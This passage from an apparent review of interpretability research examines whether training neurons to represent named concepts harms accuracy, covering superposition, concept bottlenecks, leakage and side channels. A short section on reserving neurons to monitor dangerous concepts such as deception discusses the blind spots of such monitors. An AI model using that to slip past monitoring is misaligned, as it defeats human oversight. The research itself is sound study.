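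The two groups can therefore both be right about their own penalties. One penalises rare jumps in neurons' activations, the other penalises similar representations of different inputs, and neither uses concept labels to decide which neurons to change. The results show that both penalties sometimes improve a model's scores, but they don't settle whether neurons with one meaning each make a network more or less accurate.

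### Noisy and scarce labels

The strongest case for an accuracy benefit comes from training with many wrong labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared ordinary and monosemantic features under this condition. They trained a ResNet-18 by contrastive learning, which needs no labels and teaches a network to give similar activations to two altered versions of the same picture. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its activations.

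They obtained more monosemantic features in two ways. One adds a sparse autoencoder on top of the frozen network. The other, non-negative contrastive learning, passes the network's outputs through ReLU during the first stage, so each output neuron tends to be active for pictures of only one class. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Share of wrong training labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
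|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The monosemantic features gave slightly lower accuracy with correct labels, but 11.5 and 13.7 points higher accuracy when 90% of the labels were wrong. A classifier can still learn from such labels because the errors are spread over 99 other classes, so the right class keeps 10% of the labels while each wrong one gets about 0.9%.

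In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of having few labels instead of bad ones by adjusting the whole network on only a tenth of the ImageNet-100 training pictures. Keeping the outputs non-negative raised accuracy on new pictures by 3.9 points and lowered it on the training pictures, as a regulariser should. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, which matches the linear model's prediction.

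Zhang and colleagues explain the result with a small mathematical model in which two concepts have strengths x₁ and x₂, and the task is to tell which is stronger. A monosemantic neuron represents x₁ alone, while a polysemantic one represents x₁ − x₂. With correct labels, the polysemantic neuron separates the two answers better because it contains information about both concepts. They prove that wrong labels reduce the polysemantic neuron's separation faster, and that the monosemantic neuron separates the answers better once between a quarter and a half of the labels are wrong.

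But the proof measures how clearly the labels separate along each neuron, which isn't the same as accuracy. The sign of x₁ − x₂ always shows which concept is stronger, however many labels are wrong, whereas x₁ alone often doesn't. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, a classifier with enough examples could set its boundary at x₁ − x₂ = 0 and be right every time, apart from ties. At most, the proof suggests why learning from limited noisy data might be harder.

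The experiments are more persuasive than the proof, but they leave out the obvious competitors. The main comparisons are with ordinary features, without tuned weight decay or label smoothing. Both are standard ways to limit how much a classifier fits wrong labels. The non-negative features are also sparse, and sparsity alone could limit overfitting even if the active neurons had no clear meanings.

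Zhang and colleagues found that their monosemantic features also coped better with noisy pictures, but Meta AI found that networks with less class selectivity did better on blurred and noisy pictures. Among other differences in training, Zhang and colleagues changed how a network learned without labels, or decoded it afterwards, whereas Meta AI added a selectivity term to ordinary supervised training. Given these conflicting results, class-specific neurons alone probably do not determine how robust a network is.

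In language models, Zhang and colleagues inserted ReLUs into the small set of weights that a common fine-tuning method adds to a model. Accuracy on judging the tone of film reviews rose from 92.8% to 94.8%, but the gain on following instructions was small. They checked that the added activations were sparse but did not measure whether each unit had one meaning, so these gains too may come from sparsity.

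### What a fair comparison would need

To settle the question, researchers could train the same network with weight decay, dropout, label smoothing and a concept penalty, alone and in combination. They would tune the strength of each method on validation data, with the same number of trial runs for each, and use the test images only at the end. They would do all this with a tenth of the training data and again with all of it, because any advantage of the concept penalty should depend on how much data there is.

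Equal tuning matters because picking the best of several runs can produce a gain even when the method does nothing. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.44 points, and λ has no effect. Someone who tries four values of λ and reports the best test result will see an average gain of about 0.45 points, which is larger than several of the improvements in this field.

The networks being compared should also get equal compute. If a concept penalty doubles the training time, the other networks should train for twice as long or get more tuning. The total should include the compute used to run CLIP or any other model that supplies the concepts. Where people supply the labels, it would also be useful to compare against a network trained on extra ordinary examples bought with the same money.

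Training with shuffled concepts would show whether the meaning of the labels matters. With the bird data, each species could receive the attributes of another species chosen at random, so that crows might get the attributes of canaries. The network would have the same number of concept labels, equally consistent within each species, but they would no longer describe the birds. If accuracy rose as much as with the true attributes, the gain would come from having an extra task or restraint. The gain would come from the information in the concepts if accuracy rose only with the true attributes.

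To control for the information CLIP provides, the researchers would use distillation, which means training a network on another model's outputs. They would add a linear layer that predicts CLIP's ratings from all the neurons together, and train the network to make those predictions accurate. The network could then represent "dog" with any weighted combination of neurons. Comparing it with a network whose neuron 17 has to match CLIP's rating for "dog" would isolate the effect of assigning concepts to individual neurons.

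An even closer control would apply the concept penalty after a fixed random rotation of the layer. The information, the formula and the number of concepts would stay the same, and only the alignment with neurons would disappear. If both versions were equally accurate, making neurons readable would neither reduce nor improve accuracy.

Smaller gains take more runs to detect. With a standard deviation of 0.44 points, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.20 points at the usual 5% significance level requires about 76 runs of each method, while a gain of 0.85 points requires about five. Concept-Monitor's gains in its two networks were these sizes, so only the larger one would be easy for a small laboratory to test.

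The table lists what the existing comparisons leave open.

| Study | Compared with | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (Concept-Monitor) | The same network without the penalty | CLIP's information without assigned neurons; shuffled concepts |
| Koh and colleagues (concept bottlenecks) | A standard network, and one with a concept loss but no bottleneck | Tuned standard regularisers; shuffled concepts |
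| Varshneya and colleagues (concept groups) | Published networks with weight decay | New baseline runs with equal tuning |
| Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues (MonoLoss) | The same network with weight decay | Stronger weight decay; CLIP's information without the purity loss |
| Wang and colleagues (fine-tuning) | Unmodified models and simpler suppression | Tuned standard regularisers |
| Wang and colleagues (training from scratch) | Ordinary training and one dropout rate | Tuned dropout; repeated runs |
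| Yan and colleagues (preference training) | DPO and an L1 penalty | A penalty that depends on the neurons' axes |
| Zhang and colleagues (noisy labels) | Ordinary features | Tuned weight decay and label smoothing; sparsity without single meanings |

None of these studies shows that assigning concepts to neurons beats a well-tuned standard regulariser. Koh and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of the concept labels from the effect of assigning each concept to a neuron. On the bird data, a network trained with their concept loss but no bottleneck was 3.7 points more accurate than the joint bottleneck, which has one neuron per concept. The labels helped most when training didn't dictate how the network stored them. But a bottleneck also blocks every other route to the answer, so part of the gap may come from that. Penalising only neurons 17 and 18, and leaving the rest of the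 layer free, would show how large that part is.

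## Are there atomic concepts, and enough neurons for them?

A concept regulariser needs a list of concepts, and most experiments so far have used short lists for narrow tasks, such as 112 attributes of birds. For a general-purpose network, it is unclear what should count as one item on the list, because concepts overlap. There may also be far more concepts than neurons.

### Is "dog" one concept?

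A photograph of a terrier shows a terrier, a dog, an animal and fur. If the designer gives each concept a neuron and labels the picture with all four, all four neurons should fire. The penalty worked out by hand for neuron 17 allows this, because it treats each neuron as a separate classifier.

Methods that try to make neurons independent of each other can't have perfect neurons for both a category and its subcategory. Concept whitening, for example, removes all correlation between axes. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of the pictures and animals in 40%. Every dog is an animal, so a perfect dog neuron and a perfect animal neuron would have a correlation of about 0.41, and a whitened layer can't contain both.

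Overlap between concepts also weakens the claim that an engineer can remove "dog" by switching off one neuron. If the "terrier" neuron stays on, the next layer can still use it to detect a dog. The designer could avoid this by listing only the most specific concepts, such as breeds, but then no single neuron would represent "dog".

Some concepts can't have a neuron of their own unless the layer below changes. A ReLU neuron fires only on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations it receives. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that one neuron in a sparse autoencoder can pick out a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates all the concept's examples from everything else.

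If activations are points on a plane, with terriers in the middle and other breeds all around them, no straight line can separate the terriers from the rest. Four lines can enclose them, so four neurons firing together could mean "terrier", although each one also fires on other dogs. This fails too if other breeds are scattered among the terriers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding more specific neurons does not always fix polysemantic ones, especially when one concept is part of another.

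Their proofs take the incoming activations as fixed, whereas a concept penalty also trains the layers below and could move the terriers to one side. So the result doesn't rule out a terrier neuron, but it does show that the lower layers may have to reorganise to allow one, which could reduce accuracy elsewhere.

What counts as atomic also depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues describe how the activations for a dog's head might break down into a floppy ear, short golden fur and a snout. A neuron in a later layer can combine these into "dog". The designer therefore has to decide which layer each concept belongs in. Training a neuron in an early layer to recognise dogs may produce only a detector of something that often accompanies dogs, as with the early "airplane" axis that responded to pale objects on blue.

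Different people will also list different concepts. Suppose one annotator lists "dog" and "cat" and another lists "pet". A neuron that fires equally on dogs and cats is polysemantic by the first list and monosemantic by the second. A penalty based on the first list would train it to stop firing on one of the animals, while a penalty based on the second would not change it. Zhang and colleagues formalise this by treating a concept as a set of examples. Any set of inputs that activates a neuron is then a concept, and whether the neuron is polysemantic depends on which sets people have words for.

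A designer can still train a dog neuron, but the best level of detail depends on what they want to monitor. For example, a kennel club and a self-driving car company need different lists of concepts.

### Splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid this choice by discovering the network's own concepts, but two common problems suggest that they don't find a single correct list.

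The first is feature splitting, where how finely an autoencoder divides concepts depends on how many units it has. A small autoencoder might have one unit for dogs, while a larger one trained on the same activations has separate units for terriers, poodles and spaniels.

Feature absorption is more troublesome for monitoring, because a general unit stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose the network represents an ordinary dog as (1, 0) and a terrier as (1, 1), where the first number stands for "dog" and the second for what distinguishes terriers. An autoencoder could describe the terrier in two ways:

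- A "dog" unit with direction (1, 0) and a "terrier" unit with direction (0, 1) both fire at 1. The total activation is 2.
- A "terrier" unit with direction (0.71, 0.71) fires alone at 1.41, and the "dog" unit stays off.

Both descriptions reproduce the terrier exactly, but an L1 penalty on activations favours the one with the smaller total. Training can therefore produce a "dog" unit that fires on every dog except terriers. An engineer looking at the pictures that activate it would see only dogs and might never notice that terriers are missing.

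The network in this example still has a good direction for "dog". Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, so it shows that sparsity alone can't identify the right concepts, not that no such concepts exist. Labels can help. If people label terriers as dogs, a concept regulariser penalises a dog neuron that doesn't fire on them. A purity regulariser lacks this information.

There is also evidence that the discovered list depends partly on chance. Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cites work in which autoencoders with different random starting points found different sets of features. The company builds interpretable models, which it sells as an alternative to autoencoders. But Dravid and colleagues found neurons that recur in independently trained networks, and more of them in larger networks. So many networks may naturally learn some of the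 same concepts, even if they don't share a complete list.

### Five concepts in two dimensions

Even with an agreed list of atomic concepts, a layer may have fewer neurons than there are concepts. Letting concepts share dimensions, which is called superposition, can then give a lower loss than reserving each dimension for one concept.

Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to store five equally important concepts, each either absent (0) or present (1). The next step tries to recover all five values, with the sum of the squared errors as the loss. The layer could give two concepts a dimension each and ignore the other three, or it could give all five concepts arrows of length 1, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. To read a concept, the network measures how far the activation extends along that concept's arrow, and ReLU replaces a negative reading with zero.

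If only "dog" is present, the pentagon gives "dog" a reading of 1, which is correct. The two neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees away, so their concepts get a reading of cos 72°, or 0.31, although they are absent. The other two concepts get −0.81, which becomes zero. The loss is 2 × 0.31² = 0.19. If each of the two dimensions is instead reserved for one concept, the loss is 0 when the concept present is one of those two and 1 when it isn't, which averages 0.6 over the five concepts.

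If all five concepts are present, the pentagon's arrows cancel out, so every reading is zero. The loss is then 5, compared with 3 for the reserved dimensions.

Which plan is better therefore depends on how often the concepts appear. The table assumes that they appear independently. It also assumes that the plan with reserved dimensions always outputs the average value for the three concepts it ignores, which improves that plan's score.

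| How often each concept appears | Average loss, two reserved dimensions | Average loss, pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 33% of inputs | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 90% of inputs | 0.27 | 3.73 |

Adding biases would improve the pentagon's figures, but the reserved dimensions would still do better at 90%. When concepts are rare, the pentagon does better because it stores all five, though badly, while the reserved dimensions store two perfectly and leave out the rest.

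Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in layers with real neurons. They trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features of varying importance. When each feature was present 30% of the time, every neuron was monosemantic. At 3%, a few neurons each represented many of the less important features. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

Many concepts in language are much rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues give themselves as an example. Language models contain information about several of them, although their names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Reserving a neuron for every such person would be very wasteful if the neuron did nothing else.

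An L1 penalty on the activations removed superposition from these small networks, but it raised the loss, roughly because it made the network drop the less important features. A network may also drop features without a penalty. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that, depending on the data and the width of the layer, the network with the lowest loss can leave out some features and keep the rest in superposition, even when all the features are equally important.

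The comparison changes if the limit is computing power instead of the number of neurons. Some models, called mixtures of experts, divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each input. German-specific neurons, for example, needn't run on French text. Elhage and colleagues argue that in the extreme case where inactive neurons use no computation, one could split a polysemantic neuron into dedicated ones without using more computation, so superposition would probably no longer be the best arrangement. Real hardware is far from that extreme, but the amount of computation that separate neurons need still depends on how the network is built.

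### What happens when there are enough neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested whether small networks could become monosemantic without performing worse. They created 512 artificial features, with about eight present at a time, and compressed them into an input of 64 numbers. The network had to recover all 512 features through a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons.

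They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its strongest response to any one feature made up more than 99.9% of its summed responses to all the features, each shown alone. This test is strict enough that a neuron that fires at 1 for dogs, 0.01 for cats and 0 for everything else fails, with a score of 99.0%.

In this task, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, even though some had a monosemantic neuron for nearly every feature and others had many polysemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that narrowly failed the test for monosemanticity.

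The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum before applying ReLU, so a bias of −0.3 stops it from firing unless the sum exceeds 0.3. The negative bias filters out false signals that arise because the squeezed input makes absent features look faintly present. Jermyn and colleagues then started training with biases of about −1 and let them shrink gradually. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate, with about the same loss. They were as monosemantic as the best network trained with an L1 penalty on activations, and had a lower loss.

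The effect on loss depended on the number of neurons:

| Neurons for 512 features | Loss with negative starting biases, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No detectable difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that a network develops polysemantic neurons when it has too few neurons for the task. If so, a wider layer would solve the capacity problem, but every added neuron takes more computation. They tried to save computation by removing many connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that ordinary layers did better with the same amount of computation.

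Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 65 polysemantic neurons. These slightly adjusted the estimates of all the features, so they weren't storing leftover concepts. Monosemantic neurons also disappeared almost completely when about 128 features were present at once, twice the number of values in the input. The input then no longer contained enough information to recover each feature exactly.

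These results are the best evidence that giving each concept a neuron needn't make a network worse. But the researchers invented the features, so they knew that the whole task was to recover 512 of them and could check that 1,024 neurons were enough. Nobody knows how many features there are in photographs or text, and the earlier cases of dogs and terriers suggest that the number depends on how finely we divide concepts.

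### Thirty-three thousand concepts

Guide Labs appears to have made the largest attempt to train a network on a list of named concepts. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) describes the list, which was meant to contain "coherent and atomic human-meaningful units". All the figures for the list and the language model trained on it come from the company.

The researchers started with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and computer code, and cut them into 44 million short passages. A language model gave each passage about 10 to 15 tags, such as "icy-satellites", which produced 14 million different tags. An algorithm grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters, and 62,557 remained after another check by a language model. A language model named each of these, and the researchers merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. They then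 trained a smaller model to assign the concepts to new text and used it to label 1.5 trillion tokens.

The concepts on the list, and their number, depended on the researchers' choices. They settled on 80,000 clusters because finer divisions brought little improvement for more computation, and they considered merging two concepts when their measured similarity was above 0.85. Monson and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap and hierarchy are inevitable because knowledge doesn't divide cleanly. The later technical report drops the requirement that concepts be atomic. It defines a concept by whether people recognise it, at any level from "sports" to "ranked-choice ballot counting".

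Merging tags also made some labels less accurate. In one of the company's examples, a passage describes two male gods competing for a goddess. The tag "goddess-suitors" became the concept "Divine Feminine Figures", which describes the goddess but not her suitors. About 97% of the matches between passages and concepts passed the company's check, but a match needed only 2 points out of 5, which meant the concept was at least minimally present. Language models gave most of the scores. People rated smaller samples and gave slightly higher scores.

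The resulting model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain how the concepts enter it. They insert a concept layer between the main network and the final step that chooses a word. For each token, this layer turns the network's activations **h** into a strength between 0 and 1 for every concept. It then builds a replacement for **h** by adding up the concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its strength:

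$$\bar{\mathbf h}=\sum_i k_i\mathbf K_i+\sum_j u_j\mathbf U_j$$

Here kᵢ and **K**ᵢ are the strength and vector of a known concept from the list, and uⱼ and **U**ⱼ are those of an unlabelled concept that the model learns in training. The final step is linear, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to each possible word's score, and change that score by changing the concept's strength.

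Training combines the usual language loss with three others. One compares the known concepts with the labels. The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once:

$$P = 1-\prod_t(1-p_t)$$

where p_t is the concept's strength at token t. With strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the label is positive, training raises P but doesn't specify which token should be responsible. Another loss discourages the known and discovered concepts from encoding the same information. The last trains the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever part of **h** the correct known concepts leave out.

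Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announces a model with about 33,000 known concepts, 100,000 discovered ones and a residual path for anything left over. On text not used in training, over 84% of the contribution to the predicted tokens came from concepts, and removing the residual had only a small effect on several tests. But the 84% combines known and discovered concepts, so we can't tell from it how much came from the known ones, which is the figure that matters most for a concept regulariser.

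The model also learned concepts that the list had left out. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), these discovered concepts include British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, typing errors and broken characters. They are easy for people to understand, although the company never explicitly trained the model to learn them.

The design also doesn't remove superposition. The company says the concept layer has 4% of the parameters, or about 320 million. If **h** had about 10,000 dimensions, storing one vector for each of the 33,000 known concepts would use all 320 million, so **h** presumably has fewer. The vectors of 133,000 concepts must therefore overlap in that space. People can read each concept's strength separately, but only in this one layer, and the neurons in the rest of the network can be as polysemantic as before.

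### What the concept layer cost

To measure how the concept layer affects performance, Ismail and colleagues trained models of three sizes with and without it, using two methods of generating text. At each size, models with and without the layer had almost the same average accuracy on five tests. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with the model. This is a fairer comparison than one with other companies' models, because the data and the main network were the same.

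Guide Labs also reports that Steerling-8B beat LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on average while using less computation to train. Both are now old models. The later technical report puts Steerling-8B within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It's hard to say how much of that gap comes from the concept layer and how much from the shorter training.

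The discovered concepts can encode almost anything the known ones miss, and one of the losses trains them to do so. The small drop in performance is therefore encouraging, but it isn't evidence that 33,000 atomic concepts are enough to run a language model. A stricter test would be to remove the discovered concepts and the residual and measure how far performance falls.

Other researchers can examine the released model, but Guide Labs did not release its training code, which makes the comparison with and without the concept layer harder to repeat. One participant in an online discussion of *Steerling-8B* objected that training concepts to match labels might make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. Because the final step is linear, changing a concept's strength does change the scores, which answers part of the objection. But the strength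 may not represent only what the concept's name suggests (see "Does a labelled neuron mean what its label says?").

### Neurons for a few important concepts

Supporters can avoid much of the difficulty by assigning neurons to only a few concepts. An engineer who wants to monitor 20 dangerous concepts needs only 20 neurons, which is 0.5% of a layer of 4,000. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features that their small networks learned, so reserving 0.5% of a layer might reduce the number of features it could hold by about 0.5%. Sparse Concept Anchoring does this by fixing a few concepts in place and leaving the rest to ordinary training.

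With a short list, it also matters less whether concepts are truly atomic, because the designer needs a workable boundary around each of the 20 concepts but doesn't have to divide everything else into concepts.

A concept can matter greatly to people but barely affect the training loss. In the toy networks, only the features that reduced the loss most kept their own neurons. Instructions for making a nerve agent are so rare in ordinary text that a neuron for them would barely improve a language model's predictions. Training would normally store such a concept in superposition, so the penalty would have to counteract this, and the designer would need to collect enough examples to make the penalty effective.

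Some of the concepts that matter most for safety are hard to define. "Deception" could include lying, bluffing in a game, leaving out an awkward fact and writing dialogue for a dishonest character. The designer has to decide which of these should activate the neuron, and a monitor that reads the neuron will miss whatever the designer excludes.

A short list can't protect against dangers nobody thought to include. Elhage and colleagues want to be able to list every feature in a network, partly because a complete list would help researchers rule out behaviour they hadn't anticipated. Twenty reserved neurons can't do that, but they could still give useful warnings about the things they were trained to detect.

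## Does a labelled neuron mean what its label says?

A high match score shows that a neuron fires when dogs are present. An engineer who reads or edits the neuron also relies on its value encoding only whether there is a dog, and on the rest of the network having no other source for that information. If the value encodes anything else, correcting it has side effects. The neuron can also match its label perfectly and have no influence on the answer if the network recognises dogs through other neurons.

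### A dog neuron that also gives the breed

Suppose a network has to name the breed of a dog or answer "cat", and all information from the picture must pass through neuron 17. Half the pictures show cats, and the rest show four dog breeds in equal numbers. Training could produce activations of 0 for cats, 0.82 for terriers, 0.87 for poodles, 0.92 for spaniels and 0.97 for beagles.

Any threshold between 0 and 0.8 separates the dogs from the cats without error, so the neuron gets a perfect score on a measure that treats it as on or off. The concept penalty from the hand-worked example does little to discourage this arrangement. It averages 0.11 on the dog pictures, or 0.011 after weighting by λ = 0.1. Information about the breed lowers the task loss on a dog picture by up to ln 4, or 1.39, which is over a hundred times the weighted penalty.

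Now suppose neuron 17 misses a terrier in poor light and an engineer corrects its output to 1. The value the next layer has learned for beagles is the closest to 1, so the network wrongly answers "beagle", even though the engineer was right that there was a dog.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this kind of leakage by comparing what the neuron reveals about the answer with what the true label reveals:

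$$\text{CTL} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c,\,y)-I(c,\,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

I is mutual information, ĉ is the neuron's value, c is the true label, y is the answer and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the example, H(y) is 2 bits. The true label provides 1 bit and the neuron's exact value provides both bits, so the score is 0.5. A companion score measures extra information about other concepts in the same way, as when a dog neuron's value also reveals whether there is a lead.

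### Neurons that know too much

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in concept bottlenecks, where the final answer may use only the labelled neurons. They used the same knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues, but trained a separate network for each of the ten signs of arthritis, with one neuron in the bottleneck instead of ten. For comparison, an "oracle" predicted the severity from the radiologists' grade for the same sign.

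The jointly trained networks had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, while the oracle's ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. For the least informative sign, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the network's was 0.44. That is almost as low as the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten signs, so the single neuron must have carried much more information than its label.

Some of the surplus could be finer detail about the same sign, since a grade is coarser than a continuous activation. But sequential training, where the neuron learns its sign before anything learns to predict severity, gave an error of 0.75 for that sign. Most of the leakage there came from training the two parts together.

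Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training doesn't prevent leakage altogether. They trained one neuron to recognise fours and another to recognise fives, using pictures of handwritten digits that included neither. They then fixed these neurons and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two activations. This network got 69% right, whereas the true labels, which were "no" for every picture, would have allowed only guessing, at 50%.

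The activation of a neuron labelled "four" depends on how far the picture lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". A nine might give 0.02 and a zero 0.001. Both values mean "not a four", but the difference between them carries information about the digit's shape. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, leaked information in this way, and that adding more of these concepts leaked more information.

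Leaving concepts off the list makes the problem worse. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the network had labelled neurons for only two of them. If those two had the same sign, they settled the answer; otherwise the third did. The true labels therefore allow an AUC (the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case) of at most 0.875. The jointly trained network reached 0.999, and each of its two labelled neurons also predicted the missing quantity with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a third, unlabelled neuron for the missing quantity didn't reliably help, because that neuron often learned something else.

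Concept whitening also leaks information between axes, although it removes all correlation between them. Mahinpei and colleagues aligned two axes with the digits 1 and 2, and found that they could use any axis, including those assigned to other digits, to predict whether a picture showed a 1, a 2 or a 3. One reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Another is that the purity test reduces each axis's map to one number, while the next layer receives the whole map.

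### Soft and hard values

All these neurons pass on soft values, meaning any number in a range. A hard neuron first rounds its value to 0 or 1, so a neuron for "dog" gives the next layer the same value for every breed. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) compared the two on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was still high with soft values but fell to about 0.5 with hard values, as it should with uninformative concepts.

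Rounding has drawbacks. It discards the difference between a 55% and a 99% probability of a dog. It also has no useful gradient, so the task loss can't easily train the layers below. And when the concepts leave out information the task needs, a network without leakage can't make up for it.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) shows how large this loss of accuracy can be. A bottleneck with only 22 concepts for the 200 bird species was 47.6% accurate when its upper part was trained on true labels alone. A network with 500 additional unlabelled neurons reached 73.3%.

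Even with hard values, a layer as a whole can carry extra information. Twenty hard neurons can form over a million patterns, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect.

### Wing neurons that don't look at wings

A neuron can also predict its concept from the wrong part of the picture. Margeloiu and colleagues computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a neuron. The "wing pattern" neurons responded to the entire bird, and the "leg colour" neurons didn't respond to the legs. This happened with both joint and independent training. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found neurons that relied on the whole bird or its eye to predict unrelated concepts.

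The labels may be partly to blame. Every bird of a species gets the same attribute labels, so anything that identifies a crow predicts "black wings" as well as the wings do. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that researchers should test bottlenecks on data with labels for each picture before concluding that they can't use the right features. Species-wide labels would also help explain why Saralajew and colleagues got such low accuracy from people's labels of individual photographs. Saliency maps are uncertain evidence too, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to bottlenecks.

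A direct way to check a label is to make the neuron fire only in a small area of the image and see where that area is. *Catch Your Concepts* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each neuron's map by a mask centred on its strongest response and shrinks the mask as training proceeds. Accuracy was 76.1% on the birds, against 76.7% for an ordinary network, and 73.6% on ImageNet, against 76.4%.

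The mask guarantees a compact response whether or not the neuron has learned its concept, but it doesn't determine where the response peaks. If the "yellow bill" neuron peaks on the bill in new photographs, that is some evidence that it has learned its concept, although one position in a late layer can still contain information from much of the picture.

### Equal scores, unequal leakage

Concept accuracy doesn't show whether a network is leaky. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on artificial pictures of solid shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. The researchers then replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones, which should have been the same. The λ = 0.1 network's accuracy matched the best its upper part could achieve from true labels, but the λ = 0.01 network's was 67 percentage points lower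 because its upper part had learned to use something other than the concepts.

Raising λ reduced leakage in the experiments but never eliminated it, and values above about 10 tended to harm task performance or increase leakage again. Across eight versions of five datasets, the correlation between the main leakage score and the damage from inserting true values ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

They regard a drop in accuracy after such corrections as proof of leakage in a bottleneck, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence against leakage, because a network can use the corrected concept properly and also carry extra information.

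Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this combination can be desirable and calls it benign leakage. The concept would sit in one identifiable part of the layer, which an engineer can overwrite, while the rest would supply whatever the concept list left out. To encourage this, training runs each picture again with the labelled neurons set to their true values and adds the task loss from that run.

With this extra loss, the network with 500 unlabelled neurons responded well to corrections and relied on much the same concepts as the leak-free bottleneck. On average, 4.3 of the five neurons with the largest weights for each species were the same in both networks, compared with 4.5 for two leak-free bottlenecks trained from different starting points. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

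The same loss worked on neurons that had never been trained to match a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons in an ordinary network and overwrote them with the true labels during training. Afterwards the network responded to corrections, and the neurons' own values predicted the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. So a network can respond well to corrected values even though the values it computes are only a fair guide to the concepts. That may be enough for someone who wants to correct the network, but not for someone who wants to monitor it, because monitoring relies on the neurons' own values.

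Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a leak-free network can't fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete, so allowing leakage loses nothing. This seems too strong. When a leak-free bottleneck mistakes a crow for a raven, its concept values caused the error, and an engineer can see which ones. In the network with 500 extra neurons, the cause may be in the unnamed neurons.

### Work done outside the labelled neurons

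A side channel is any route to the answer that avoids the labelled neurons, and those 500 neurons are an example. A penalty on neurons 17 and 18 of a 256-neuron layer leaves the other 254 free to act as a side channel. In Steerling-8B, the discovered concepts and the residual path are also side channels.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a network relies on such a route. They run it once normally and once with the side channel's values replaced by ones that don't depend on the picture. Their sidechannel independence score, or SIS, is the share of answers that stay the same:

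$$\text{SIS} = \frac{\text{answers unchanged without the side channel}}{\text{all answers}}$$

If 600 answers out of 1,000 stay the same, the SIS is 60%. Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58 to 62% for this case, but the formula they cite gives about 56 to 64%.

The regulariser penalises the difference between the network's outputs with and without the side channel. If the network gives "young" a probability of 0.9 with the side channel and 0.6 without it, one version of the penalty is 0.3 times a strength β. This pushes the network towards reaching the same answer from the concepts alone.

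Networks trained without the penalty used the side channel heavily, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient and the upper part was flexible enough to use them. When the penalty was added, those networks reached high accuracy without the side channel. On photographs of celebrities, the most accurate linear model for judging whether a face was young scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty moved most of the weight from unnamed neurons to concepts such as grey hair.

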